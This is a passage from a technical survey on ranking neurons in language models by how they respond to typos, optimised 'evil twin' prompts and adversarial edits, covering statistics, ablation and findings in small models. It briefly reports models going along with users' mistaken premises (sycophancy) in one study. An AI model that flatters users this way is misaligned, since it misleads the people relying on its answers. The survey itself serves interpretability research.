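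In the three-neuron example, B alone separates the two sets almost perfectly, so the probe would probably give little or no weight to A and C. If a fourth neuron had the same activations as B, the probe could put all the weight on one of them and give the other a score of zero, even though both shift equally. Fan and colleagues note that penalising the squares of the weights instead makes a probe more likely to find groups of neurons that work together.

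Scale matters here too, because a neuron whose activations are a hundred times smaller needs a weight a hundred times larger to have the same influence, and the penalty discourages large weights. Standardising each neuron's activations first solves this.

Researchers often combine methods. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons with the largest mean differences. They then trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeated this until they had the number of neurons they wanted. Melamed and colleagues also chose dimensions by mean difference before training probes to recognise optimised prompts. Filtering this way saves computation but keeps the bias of the mean difference, so Neuron B might be removed before the probe is trained.

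### Neuron sensitivity in image models

The idea of ranking neurons by their response to an attack is older than its use on language models. In 2019, it appeared in research on image classifiers under the name "neuron sensitivity". Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, compared each picture $x_j$ with a copy $x'_j$ in which an attack had changed the pixels imperceptibly. The sensitivity of neuron $i$ is

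$$\sigma_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\dim F_i(x_j)} \left\| F_i(x_j) - F_i(x'_j) \right\|_1.$$

In these networks, a "neuron" $F_i$ is a channel that outputs a grid of numbers, so the formula averages the absolute change over the grid and then over all the pictures. For a language model neuron at a single token, the formula reduces to the average of $|a_i(p'_j) - a_i(p_j)|$. The comparison is always paired. The researchers chose the top $k$ neurons in each layer.

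Sensitivity takes absolute values before averaging, so it can detect responses that the mean difference misses. A neuron that rises by 5 on half the prompts and falls by 5 on the other half has a mean difference of zero but a sensitivity of 5. The drawback is that random fluctuations don't cancel out either. A neuron whose activation changes whenever the text does will score highly, even if the kind of change makes no difference.

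Zhang and colleagues therefore had good reason to compare attacks with random noise. They measured changes relative to each neuron's normal output. The relative change grew from layer to layer under attack, but with random noise it peaked at the third layer, dropped, and then grew again. Neurons shifted much less in a network trained on attacked images. In one late layer, the same attack produced an average relative change of 0.12 in that network, compared with 0.72 in the ordinary one.

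*One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) defines "sensitivity" quite differently, as the smallest change to a neuron's output that would make the network misclassify the input:

$$\min\, |\delta| \quad\text{such that adding } \delta \text{ to neuron } i \text{ changes the classification.}$$

Here a small value means a sensitive neuron, and the definition doesn't use altered inputs. Suppose the right answer leads the nearest wrong one by 1 point, and the output gradients in the example measure how that lead changes with each neuron's activation. If the lead changed linearly, neuron A would have to move by 1/0.01 = 100 to overturn the answer, neuron B by 1/0.1 = 10, and neuron C by only 1/2 = 0.5. Neuron A has the largest average shift in the example, but that shift is only 4% of the change needed to overturn the answer.

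### Shift times gradient

A ranking can take into account both how far a neuron moves and how strongly it influences the output. First the researcher chooses an output $y$, such as the score for "cygnet" minus the score for a wrong answer. Then the score of neuron $i$ is

$$g_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[a_i(p'_j) - a_i(p_j)\big]\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}(p_j).$$

The fraction at the end is the output gradient on the natural prompt. If we assume the gradients in the table are the same on every prompt, neuron A scores 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, neuron B scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and neuron C scores 1.0 × 2 = 2. The order is therefore C, B, A, whereas the mean difference put A first and the standardised difference put B first.

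Shift times gradient, often called attribution patching, estimates the effect of patching a neuron's activation from the altered prompt into the natural one. Patching all 239,616 neurons of Gemma 2 2B one at a time takes 239,616 runs per pair of prompts. Estimating the effects for all of them takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradients.

Multiplying a neuron's shift by its gradient gives only an estimate of the effect on the output. As in the token search, the gradient is reliable only for small movements, and neuron C moves from 0 to 10 on the prompts that activate it. The estimate predicts a change of 20 in the output on those prompts, but later layers may well respond less and less as the activation grows. The estimate is therefore least reliable for neuron C, which it ranks first. Adding up the estimates for many neurons causes further errors, because the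 effect of changing one may depend on the others.

A neuron's gradient on the natural prompt can also be misleadingly close to zero if the neuron affects the answer only after a later neuron switches on. The ranking applies only to the chosen output. For example, a neuron that makes the model answer in another language might have little effect on the difference between "cygnet" and one wrong English word.

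### Units with very large activations

The problem with Neuron A can be much worse in real models. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a handful of values in the residual stream that were thousands of times larger than the rest. They call an activation massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size in its layer. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while the median size was about 0.2.

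Massive activations can make a ranking by mean difference misleading. If two sets of 100 prompts differ only by chance, the average of a massive unit with a standard deviation of 141 would typically be off by 141/√100, or about 14, in each set. The two averages would then typically differ by about 20. For an ordinary unit with a standard deviation of 0.5, they would typically differ by about 0.07. The massive unit would rank first even without a real shift.

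These values appear only at particular tokens, so the choice of token matters too. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. A one-sentence prompt may therefore have a massive activation at its last token, while a matched prompt without a full stop has none there. In GPT-2, they occur only at the first token, so the average over a prompt's tokens depends on its length. If one value is 2,500 and the rest are near zero, the average is about 250 over ten tokens but about 62.5 over 40. Leaving out the first token removes this difference.

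Massive activations occur in the residual stream, but neurons help to produce them. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single input channel to one feed-forward layer controls whether they appear. When that channel takes an extreme value, the layer's output approaches a mixture of a few columns of its output matrix, each of which holds one neuron's output weights. This suggests that a few neurons are extremely active at the tokens where this happens and could dominate a neuron ranking too.

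A model can depend on a massive activation even if small changes in its value matter little. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, replaced these activations with zero and measured perplexity on text from Wikipedia. Perplexity rose from 8 to 102 in Gemma 2 2B and from 9 to 6,249 in Llama-3.2-1B, but changed by less than 1% in GPT-2. When they replaced the activations with their average values instead, perplexity stayed practically the same in all three models. So the small changes that push such a unit up a ranking seem to make little difference to how these models perform on ordinary text.

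Other residual-stream dimensions are large on most inputs, not just at a few tokens. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) defines a dimension as an outlier if its median activation is among the most extreme 1% of all values in its layer. The researchers found between 4 and 36 outlier dimensions in the last layer of each of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They did not test small models. In most of the models they tested, the outlier dimensions raise the probability of common words such as "the", so a shift in one of them may mean only that a common word has become more or less likely to come next.

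A few dimensions in GPT-2 small distort comparisons between its internal vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured the similarity of the model's vectors for pairs of words using cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. When they removed the three most influential of the 768 dimensions in the final layer, the new similarities accounted for only 23% of the variation in the old ones. Across the models they tested, the dimensions that dominated similarity were generally not those that most affected the model's predictions when set to zero. The dominant dimensions were strongly associated with punctuation and with a word's position, both of which often differ between natural and optimised prompts. Standardising every dimension largely corrected the similarity measure.

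### Always-active neurons and differences between layers

Some neurons are highly active whatever the prompt. Herring and colleagues ran a varied set of prompts and removed from their results every neuron that was among the top 0.1% of activations on at least 80% of them. This precaution is sensible, but it can discard real responses. If an activation of 40 is high enough to meet the criterion, the filter would remove neuron A even if a paired comparison showed that typos raise its activation by 4 every time. The results also depend on the 80% cut-off, since the filter keeps a neuron that is in the top 0.1% on 70% of prompts.

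The typical size of activations can also vary between layers. If activations in layer 20 are ten times those in layer 2, a ranking of raw differences across the whole model will favour layer 20. Zhang and colleagues prevented this by ranking each layer separately. However, every layer then contributes the same number of top neurons, including layers where the alteration has hardly any effect.

To compare layers, they divided the change by the size of the original output:

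$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\left\| F_i(x_j) - F_i(x'_j) \right\|_1}{\left\| F_i(x_j) \right\|_1}.$$

This "sensitivity ratio" can differ greatly before and after a nonlinearity. In the twelfth convolutional layer of one network, the same attack gave an average ratio of 1.09 before the ReLU and 20.60 after it. A ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so many channels probably had almost no output on the original picture, and the formula divided by a number close to zero. GeLU neurons are near zero for most negative inputs, so they could cause the same problem in GPT-2. The standardised difference and AUROC are safer for comparing layers, because multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten leaves both unchanged.

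### How many neurons pass by chance

With enough neurons, some will by chance seem to respond to typos. A p-value is the chance that a neuron with no real response would score at least as high as the one observed. If a researcher accepts every neuron with a p-value below 1%, about 2,400 of the 239,616 neurons in Gemma 2 2B will pass even if none of them responds to typos. If 5,000 pass, nearly half could be false positives.

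Small sets of prompts make this worse. With eight pairs, a neuron that is equally likely to rise or fall on each pair has a 1 in 256 chance of rising on all eight. Among 239,616 such neurons, about 936 would rise on every pair by chance, and about as many would fall on every pair. With 20 pairs, the expected number that rise every time drops to about 0.2.

Larger prompt sets don't solve the problem for weak responses. With 100 unpaired prompts of each kind, an unresponsive neuron's standardised difference has a typical error of √(2/100), or 0.14, due to chance. Neuron A's score of 0.5 is about 3.5 times that. If the errors follow a bell curve, roughly 50 unresponsive neurons in Gemma 2 2B would score at least 0.5, but none would score close to neuron B's 4.

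A permutation test measures how large the scores get by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels "natural" and "altered" among the prompts, so that the labels no longer have any connection with the text, and scores every neuron again. If the prompts are paired, the researcher should instead swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs. The process is repeated perhaps 1,000 times.

To correct for testing many neurons, the researcher records the highest score that any neuron reaches in each shuffle. A neuron passes only if its real score is higher than 95% of those maxima. If no neuron responds, the chance that any passes is about 5%. The researcher should standardise the scores first, or a massive activation could set the maximum every time and prevent neuron B from passing.

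This standard is strict, and a researcher who only wants a list of candidates may accept some errors. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \leq 0.05 \times \frac{i}{239{,}616}.$$

The researcher keeps that neuron and all those before it. If the p-values meet the procedure's assumptions about how neurons vary together, then on average no more than about 5% of the neurons kept are false discoveries, or about 60 in a list of 1,200.

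Both methods require independent prompts. If the 100 altered prompts are ten typos in each of ten definitions, the researcher has only ten independent examples and should shuffle the labels of each definition's prompts together. Almost any change to a prompt will move most neurons a little, so with enough data nearly every neuron will show a statistically significant shift. A low p-value doesn't show that a shift is large or specific to typos, so the researcher still needs control prompts.

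### Whether the ranking is stable

A neuron can pass a statistical test and still change rank from one sample of prompts to the next, as neuron C would. In a sample of 20 altered prompts, the chance that none activates it is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, and its score would then be zero. The chance that it fires at most once is 39%, in which case its mean difference would be at most 0.5 and it would rank below neuron B.

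Resampling shows how much the ranking depends on which pairs were sampled. The researcher draws 100 pairs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and ranks the neurons again. After many such draws, the researcher calculates how often each neuron reached the top $k$. With $k = 100$, a neuron that reaches the top 100 in 95% of draws is a better candidate than one that ranked tenth in the original sample but reaches the top 100 in only half of the draws.

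The researcher can also count how many neurons two top-$k$ lists share. Two random lists of $k$ neurons from a total of $n$ share $k^2/n$ on average. Antverg and Belinkov compared lists of 100 from the 768 dimensions in a layer of multilingual BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. The chance level was 13, but the Spanish and French lists, ranked by the mean difference between singular and plural, shared 70. For two lists of 1,200 neurons from Gemma 2 2B, the chance level is 6.

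A correlation between two complete rankings is less useful, because most of the 239,616 neurons may have no real response. Their order would then be mostly noise, which could hide close agreement at the top. Fan and colleagues point out that rank correlation doesn't directly apply to the top lists alone, because the lists contain different neurons.

Fan and colleagues compared six methods of ranking neurons by how much their lists overlapped. In a test on parts of speech in BERT, the mean-difference list had the highest average overlap with the others, 0.27 on a scale where identical lists score 1 and a random list scored 0.02. They take agreement between methods as a sign that a neuron carries real information. That seems reasonable, but a neuron that fires on rare tokens could score well on the mean difference, AUROC and probe weight and still have nothing to do with optimisation.

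The top neurons rank high partly by luck, so their scores will usually fall on new prompts, which is why the procedure ends with a retest. If the retest uses a probe, high accuracy is weak evidence for the ranking. In Fan and colleagues' test, a probe trained on the best list of 100 dimensions identified parts of speech with 0.98 accuracy, but one trained on 100 random dimensions reached 0.92. Antverg and Belinkov found cases in which one type of probe did better with a reversed ranking than another type did with its own best ranking. A fair retest therefore needs a comparison probe of the same type, trained on the same number of random neurons.

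Testing a neuron on new prompts of the same two kinds still won't show what else activates it. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that distinguished scientific paper titles from other randomly chosen text almost perfectly on held-out data, but titles accounted for less than half of all its activations. Most of the rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the random text to affect the score. Similarly, a neuron that perfectly separates misspelt definitions from clean ones might activate mostly on usernames or chemical formulas, and the researcher would have to run the model on a large amount of ordinary text to find out.

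## What searches in small models have found

In an early search, Kervadec and colleagues asked whether prompts that retrieve the same facts from a model also activate the same neurons. Their models were OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, which have 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In each task, the model had to complete one kind of fact, such as which continent a place belongs to, for up to 1,000 subjects. They compared three types of prompt:

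- Human prompts were readable paraphrases.
- Discrete machine prompts were strings of five real tokens chosen by the AutoPrompt algorithm.
- Continuous machine prompts were five vectors that went into the model in place of token embeddings and did not have to match any real token.

The machine prompts produced more right answers than the human ones. In OPT-1.3b, average accuracy was 28.8% for human prompts, 46.1% for discrete machine prompts and 58.0% for continuous ones, and the order was the same in OPT-350m. One discrete prompt that beat sensible human wording was "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]". A neuron that responds to such strange prompts therefore isn't necessarily a sign of failure.

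### Overlap between active neurons

Kervadec and colleagues counted a neuron as active for a prompt if its activation was above zero for more than 20% of the subjects. They measured the overlap in active neurons between prompts about the same kind of fact as intersection over union, multiplied by 100. If each prompt activates 1,000 neurons and they share 500, the overlap is 500 out of 1,500, or 33.

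Average overlap ranged from 33 to 66 for prompts of the same type and from 13 to 26 for prompts of different types. The figures for different types may not be far above chance. Two prompts that each activated a random fifth of all neurons would have an overlap of 11, and at a random third the overlap would be 20.

The models gave the same answer more often to pairs of human prompts that shared more neurons, with a correlation of 0.66 in OPT-350m and 0.60 in OPT-1.3b. Pairs of discrete machine prompts had similar correlations, 0.55 and 0.61. But when one prompt was human and the other a discrete machine prompt, the correlation was only 0.01 in the smaller model and 0.13 in the larger, so the number of neurons such a pair shares barely predicts whether the model will answer both prompts alike.

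This contrast is less striking than it looks, for two reasons. First, a correlation shrinks when one of the quantities barely varies, and the neuron overlap between prompt types may be low for nearly every pair. Second, human prompts with similar embeddings activated similar neurons (correlations of 0.73 and 0.65), so similar wording could explain both the shared neurons and the shared answers. Still, a large neuron shift between a readable prompt and a machine-made one doesn't show that the output has changed.

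The difference between prompt types did not depend on the subject matter. Kervadec and colleagues trained classifiers on the neurons of each layer and tested them on kinds of facts not used in training. At every layer of both models, the classifiers distinguished any two prompt types well above the 50% chance level. About 99.5% of their weights were zero, so a few neurons per layer were enough. However, the researchers did not compare the prompts with random strings of tokens, so these neurons may respond to strange text in general.

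### What the type-specific neurons respond to

Kervadec and colleagues looked for neurons typical of a single prompt type to see what those neurons do. A neuron qualified if it had a large output gradient and was among the 20% most often activated by one type and the 20% least often activated by each of the others. Very few neurons passed. OPT-350m had 14 typical of human prompts, 4 of discrete machine prompts and 58 of continuous ones. OPT-1.3b had 6, 4 and 238, respectively.

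They then ran the models on Wikipedia and listed the vocabulary items that activated each of these neurons most. In OPT-350m, the neurons for human prompts responded to words such as "why", "noticed" and "really". Those for discrete machine prompts responded largely to programming terms, including "iterator" and "filename", and those for continuous prompts responded to symbols and fragments of code. The pattern was less clear in OPT-1.3b, where the neurons for discrete machine prompts also responded to ordinary words such as "early" and "complex".

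Kervadec and colleagues tentatively conclude that only natural prompts use the model's properly linguistic machinery. Their evidence on discrete prompts is thin, though, because it comes from only four neurons per model, and they acknowledge that rare tokens can distort the word lists. They also can't explain how a neuron that responds to code would help a model name a continent. The prompts do rely on something the model learned in training, even if nobody intended it to learn that. When the team repeated the AutoPrompt search on copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights, the resulting prompts scored 0% in nearly every case.

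### Searching for prompts that excite a neuron

Wikipedia contains little text that looks like an optimised prompt, so a neuron's strongest responses may never occur there. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) reversed the usual search by starting with a neuron and optimising a prompt to activate it. They used Pythia-12B, which at 12 billion parameters is well above this report's size limit for a small model, but the method would work on smaller ones.

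The search looks for a prompt $p$ that maximises

$$a_i(p) - \lambda H(p),$$

where $a_i(p)$ is the neuron's activation and $H(p)$ is the average surprise per token, measured by the model itself. With a small $\lambda$ the search produces gibberish, and with a large one it produces more natural text that excites the neuron less. Since the best setting differs from neuron to neuron, Thompson and colleagues ran eight values of $\lambda$ side by side.

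The researchers studied neuron 5 in layer 10 most closely. It responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", which a researcher could discover from ordinary text. The search also found the misspelling "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie example, if" and "for EX'd example", which suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases and becomes more active when more than one is present. Optimised prompts with a surprise of 4 per token, close to the average for short passages of the model's training text, produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the strongest examples from 500 million tokens of that text.

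Ordinary text therefore shows roughly what subject this neuron responds to but understates how active it can become. The optimised prompts contain an unusual concentration of what the neuron ordinarily detects, so they make it more active than it ever was on the training text. Someone ranking neurons by how much their activation shifts between natural prompts and these optimised ones might therefore mistake it for an adversarial neuron.

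The reverse search can mislead too. Activations above 5 in neuron 5 come mainly from phrases about examples, but many unrelated prompts produce lower values. Neuron 1000 in layer 3 had no clear meaning even at its highest activations, which came from words for components, numbered lists and "depending". The search can also get stuck. In 60 runs on neuron 5 from different starting prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so one run with a low maximum doesn't show that a neuron's range is small.

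### Recognising optimised prompts from a few dimensions

Melamed and colleagues studied evil twins, unreadable prompts optimised to reproduce the outputs of readable ones, in 17 open models ranging from SmolLM2-135M to Llama 3.2 3B. They also studied a six-layer model with a vocabulary of whole words, trained on children's stories. In each layer, they trained a probe on the few residual-stream dimensions whose mean values differed most between natural and optimised prompts. The probes recognised optimised prompts with high accuracy even with very few dimensions.

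Two baselines are meant to show that this is specific to optimised prompts. Probes comparing two sets of natural prompts were close to chance, as expected. Probes comparing natural prompts with random ones were also close to chance, which is surprising because random tokens are very unlikely to form a sentence, and a model that predicts text should represent them differently from natural prompts. Natural prompts also tend to end in a full stop, so a dimension that detects full stops should be enough to separate them from strings with random endings.

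Melamed and colleagues say only that the random prompts were randomly generated. The result would be strong evidence that the top dimensions respond to optimisation, and not just to strange text, if they drew each token from the whole vocabulary, but much weaker evidence if they assembled the prompts from natural text.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared optimised changes directly with random ones but did not rank neurons. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5, up to about 1.5 billion parameters, on 300 Wikipedia passages. Their attack chose replacement tokens to make each passage as improbable as possible under the model. For every token the attack replaced, they made a control with a random token in the same position.

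Replacing up to 30% of tokens raised the average surprise per token in GPT-2 small from 3.92 to 8.52 for the random changes and 11.03 for the attack. The attack also had the larger effect in the other five models. In GPT-2 small, the researchers also compared internal activations using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged. They first removed the five dimensions that varied most, so that outliers would not dominate. Activations for the attacked passages differed more from the originals than those for the random controls did.

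Optimised edits therefore change GPT-2 small's activations more than random edits in the same places. But the attacked passages were also more surprising than the controls, because the attack was designed to make them so. A neuron that responds to surprising text could account for the difference. A control with equally surprising but unoptimised text would help show whether it does.

### Different activations, similar outputs

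Evil twins produce different internal activations from the original prompts but similar outputs. To find where in the model the two converge, Melamed and colleagues took each layer's output at the last token, passed it directly to the model's final step, and measured how much the resulting predictions differed between the evil twin and the original prompt.

In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions were similar in the early layers, drifted apart in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. In models without that training, the predictions differed more at the start but also converged at the end. Early layers aren't trained to have their outputs read as predictions, so the results there are hard to interpret. The late convergence is more informative because it shows that a large shift in a middle layer can be almost gone by the time the model predicts a token. A ranking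 that includes middle layers may therefore pick out units whose changes later layers largely cancel.

### Typo neurons and typo heads

Misspellings are a smaller change than replacing the whole prompt, and Tsuji and colleagues designed their ranking to isolate them. They averaged each neuron's activation over the pieces of the damaged word and the last token before the answer. The score of neuron $i$ is

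$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i(\text{typo}) - \max\big(\bar{a}_i(\text{clean}),\, \bar{a}_i(\text{split})\big),$$

where the split prompts contain the correctly spelt word in as many pieces as the misspelt one. Suppose a neuron averages 0.2 on clean prompts, 1.0 on split ones and 1.1 on typos. Its score is only 0.1, because nearly all of its response comes from the split. A neuron that typos silence gets a negative score, so this method cannot find it.

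Tsuji and colleagues call the top 0.5% typo neurons. All the models had many in the middle layers. Gemma 2 models also had many in the first fifth of their layers and few in the last fifth, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models had many in the last fifth. The researchers suggest that Gemma 2 repairs typos as it assembles word pieces into words, and that the other two families do so later, as they turn internal representations back into tokens. This is a guess based on what other researchers think early and late layers do. With 16 typos per definition instead of one, Gemma 2 also had more typo neurons in its late layers, so their location can vary within a family.

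In the Gemma 2 models, neurons were also ranked separately for typos that left the answer right and typos that made it wrong. When the model succeeded, typo neurons were more common between about 20% and 40% of the way through the layers. When Gemma 2 2B failed, more of them were around the very middle. This comparison covers only the locations of the top-ranked neurons, so it can't show whether any one of them repairs typos or is disrupted by them.

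Attention heads may also respond to typos. A head is a part of an attention layer that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Tsuji and colleagues measured how evenly each head spread its attention and found that a few spread it much more widely when the input contained a typo. Very few heads became more focused, and those heads changed far less.

Chan and colleagues saw something similar in the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The more a head behaved this way, the more its attention tended to spread when the text was altered, with correlations from 0.27 for random character changes to 0.61 for shuffled tokens. One plausible explanation is that altered text contains fewer exact repetitions for these heads to match.

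### Top-ranked units also matter for ordinary prompts

If typo neurons only handled typos, removing them would not reduce accuracy on clean definitions. Tsuji and colleagues chose the neurons using 100 definitions, set the neurons' activations to zero, and tested the model on the remaining definitions. The table gives accuracy on clean definitions and then on definitions with one typo for the models with up to about 3 billion parameters.

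| Model | No neurons removed | Random 0.5% removed | Typo neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.00 / 0.69 | 0.91 / 0.61 | 0.73 / 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.97 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.91 | 0.84 / 0.71 |

Typo neurons are clearly more important than random ones. But removing them from Gemma 2 2B lowered its score by 16 percentage points on clean definitions and 13 on misspelt ones. Both Llama models' scores also fell more on clean definitions. Only Qwen 2.5 3B's score fell more on misspelt definitions, by 21 points against 16 on clean ones. Tsuji and colleagues infer that typo neurons also process grammar or word structure in general. They ran each experiment once, with one random set of neurons for comparison, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

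Removing heads gave less consistent results. In Gemma 2 2B, clean accuracy fell to 0.81 without the top three typo heads and to 0.87 without three random heads. The gap was much wider in Qwen 2.5 3B, where accuracy was 0.46 without the typo heads and 0.97 without the random ones. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.07 or less whichever heads were removed, so nothing about typos can be inferred from its scores.

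Melamed and colleagues tested their expectation that optimised prompts would depend more heavily than natural ones on the dimensions that distinguished the two. They set the top distinguishing dimensions to zero, one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. Removing these dimensions changed the tokens more than removing random ones did, but in most layers the effect was about as large for natural prompts as for optimised ones. The first and last layers were exceptions in some models.

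The way Melamed and colleagues chose the dimensions could explain this. Ranking by mean difference favours dimensions with large values, and setting such a dimension to zero can disrupt a model whatever the prompt. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing massive activations in Gemma 2 2B did great damage, but replacing them with their averages did almost none. Repeating Melamed and colleagues' test with averages instead of zeros would show whether the shift itself matters or only the presence of a large value.

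### Rankings based on variability and influence

*Prompt PerturbAItions* ranks sparse features by how much their activation varies when different words are added to a question, rather than by mean difference. It calls the quarter that varied most "variant features" and the quarter that varied least "core features". The features come from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate what a feed-forward layer does. The models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-1.7B.

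On elementary science questions, the variant features' average activation was 0.051 without an added word, 0.106 with a polite word and 0.134 with a strongly abusive one. The core features' average fell from 0.280 to between 0.162 and 0.191. The study suggests that added words may redirect computation away from stable reasoning.

There are reasons to doubt that interpretation. The researchers chose variant features whose activations had changed, so a large change is partly a result of the selection. Choosing the features with one set of words and testing them with another would avoid this. The standardised differences were also tiny, at most 0.11 for the variant features, although the average more than doubled. A feature that stays constant might also have nothing to do with reasoning and only respond to the question's format.

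A less circular check uses each feature's estimated influence on the answer, which was not used to select the features. On average, influence changed by 49% for variant features and 40% for core ones, but on one of the three sets of questions it changed more for core features.

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, built influence into the ranking itself. To study sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken claim, they compared prompts with wrong and correct premises and looked at the model's scores for "No" and "Yes". They multiplied each neuron's shift by the effect of its output weights on the difference between those two scores:

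$$I_i = (d \cdot v_i)\,\big[a_i(p') - a_i(p)\big],$$

where $v_i$ is the neuron's output weights and $d$ is the direction in the residual stream that favours "No" over "Yes". This resembles shift times gradient, but it includes only a neuron's direct effect on the final scores and ignores what later layers do with its output. It needs no backward pass.

Ranking by shift alone worked less well. When Liu and colleagues removed the 50 neurons with the largest shifts, the effect was smaller than when they removed only the top ten. They attribute this to neurons that pushed in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. But their own score also discards direction, because they combine it across prompts as a root mean square. Their score's advantage may have more to do with leaving out neurons that shift a lot but barely affect the output.

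The neuron lists were fairly stable. Three ways of altering the premises gave top-50 lists that shared 30 to 35 neurons, whereas random lists would share almost none. In Qwen3.5-2B, removing 20 neurons stopped the model from giving in to users over several turns, which it had done on 11 of 30 questions. With so few questions, the true rate after removal could still be several per cent. The removal also made the model worse at correcting false claims in a single turn, while doubling the activations of ten of these neurons raised the correction rate from 52% to 88% on 200 questions. Like the typo neurons, these neurons ranked highly for a failure but also supported a useful behaviour.

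### Differences between model families and sizes

In all these models, altered prompts can be detected from a handful of units. The top-ranked units also matter for unaltered prompts. Tsuji and colleagues found this in all ten of their models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and Melamed and colleagues found it in most layers of theirs. The units' locations are much less consistent, as the typo neurons of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 show.

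With one typo per definition, the Llama 3 models became more accurate with size, scoring 0.69 at 1 billion parameters, 0.90 at 3 billion and 0.94 at 8 billion. The effect of size on typo neurons depends on the model family. Removing them from Gemma 2 models lowered accuracy on clean definitions by 16 points at 2 billion parameters, 7 at 9 billion and 4 at 27 billion. The loss also shrank steadily with size in Qwen 2.5, but in Llama 3 it fell from 27 points to 13 and then rose to 17. Larger models may spread the same work over more neurons, but the Llama 3 results don't fit that explanation well.

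Kervadec and colleagues noticed that human and machine prompts tended to share more neurons in OPT-1.3b than in OPT-350m, and wondered whether larger models process the two more alike, but two models are too few to establish a trend. In the four GPT-2 models that Chan and colleagues tested, the difference in damage between an attack and random edits showed no trend with model size. With up to 30% of tokens replaced, the attack raised surprise per token by 2.51 more than random edits did in the smallest model, then by 1.46, 2.33 and 2.05 more as size increased.

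A small model can also look robust because it has little accuracy to lose. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, adding a random word cut Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 24.4% to 15.7%, while Llama 3.2 1B went from 11.1% to 10.0%, a statistically insignificant drop. Both models had to answer in a single token. When models could answer freely, added words had smaller and mostly insignificant effects, so part of Gemma's apparent fragility came from the test format.

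## Whether the neurons found cause the changed output

A neuron's activation can change a great deal between a clean prompt and an altered one without affecting the answer. Suppose the typo in "a young s5wan" raises a neuron's activation from 0.2 to 5, and Gemma 2 2B answers "duckling" instead of "cygnet". The neuron's output weights may point in a direction that no later layer uses and that barely affects any token's score. A second neuron may also shift and cancel the first one's effect. Or the neuron may be in a late layer and become active only because earlier layers have already made "duckling" the most probable answer, so that its shift is a result of the failure.

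A neuron's influence can also depend on how the model was trained. Herring and colleagues found that both base and instruction-tuned models had neurons that distinguished two kinds of request, but these neurons controlled behaviour only in the tuned models.

To separate causes from by-products, researchers change a neuron's activation while the model runs and keep the prompt the same. If the answer changes, the neuron can affect it. Whether the test also shows that the neuron explains the typo's effect depends on the activation value and prompt they use.

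### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers can replace a neuron's activation with zero (zero ablation), its average (mean ablation), or its activation on another prompt from the same dataset (resample ablation). García-Carrasco and colleagues prefer resampling because the values come from real runs. Zeros and random noise can put the model in a state that no real prompt produces, so the damage they do may be misleading.

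If a neuron's activation is always near 40, setting it to zero (zero ablation) changes it far more than a typo is likely to. Replacing it with its average (mean ablation) keeps the usual level and removes only the variation between prompts. If zero ablation ruins the answer but mean ablation does not, the answer depends on that usual level but not on the information the neuron carries about the prompt. Owen and colleagues found this pattern when they ablated massive activations.

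Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. Let $a(p)$ be a neuron's activation on a clean prompt and $a(p')$ its activation on the altered one. If a researcher replaces the clean activation with a value $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(p) + a(p')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(p') - a(p).$$

A dose of 1 leaves the clean activation in place, and a dose of −1 swaps in the activation from the altered prompt. Ahmad and colleagues used pairs of true and false statements, but the formula works for any pair of prompts on which the neuron's activation differs. Suppose a typo lowers a neuron's activation from 3 to 1, and its average over many prompts is 2.5:

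| Replacement value | Dose |
|---|---|
| 3 (clean activation) | 1 |
| 2.5 (average over many prompts) | 0.5 |
| 2 (midpoint of the pair) | 0 |
| 1 (activation with the typo) | −1 |
| 0 | −2 |

Zero ablation moves this neuron 1.5 times as far as the typo, while mean ablation moves it a quarter as far. For another definition, the typo might raise the same neuron from 0.5 to 2, and zero ablation would then move it in the opposite direction, with a dose of about 1.67. Averaging the effect of zero ablation over many definitions therefore mixes interventions that differ in strength and direction.

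### Copying activations in both directions

Activation patching avoids this problem because it uses the neuron's own activation from the other prompt in the pair. A full test of a group of top-ranked neurons could go like this:

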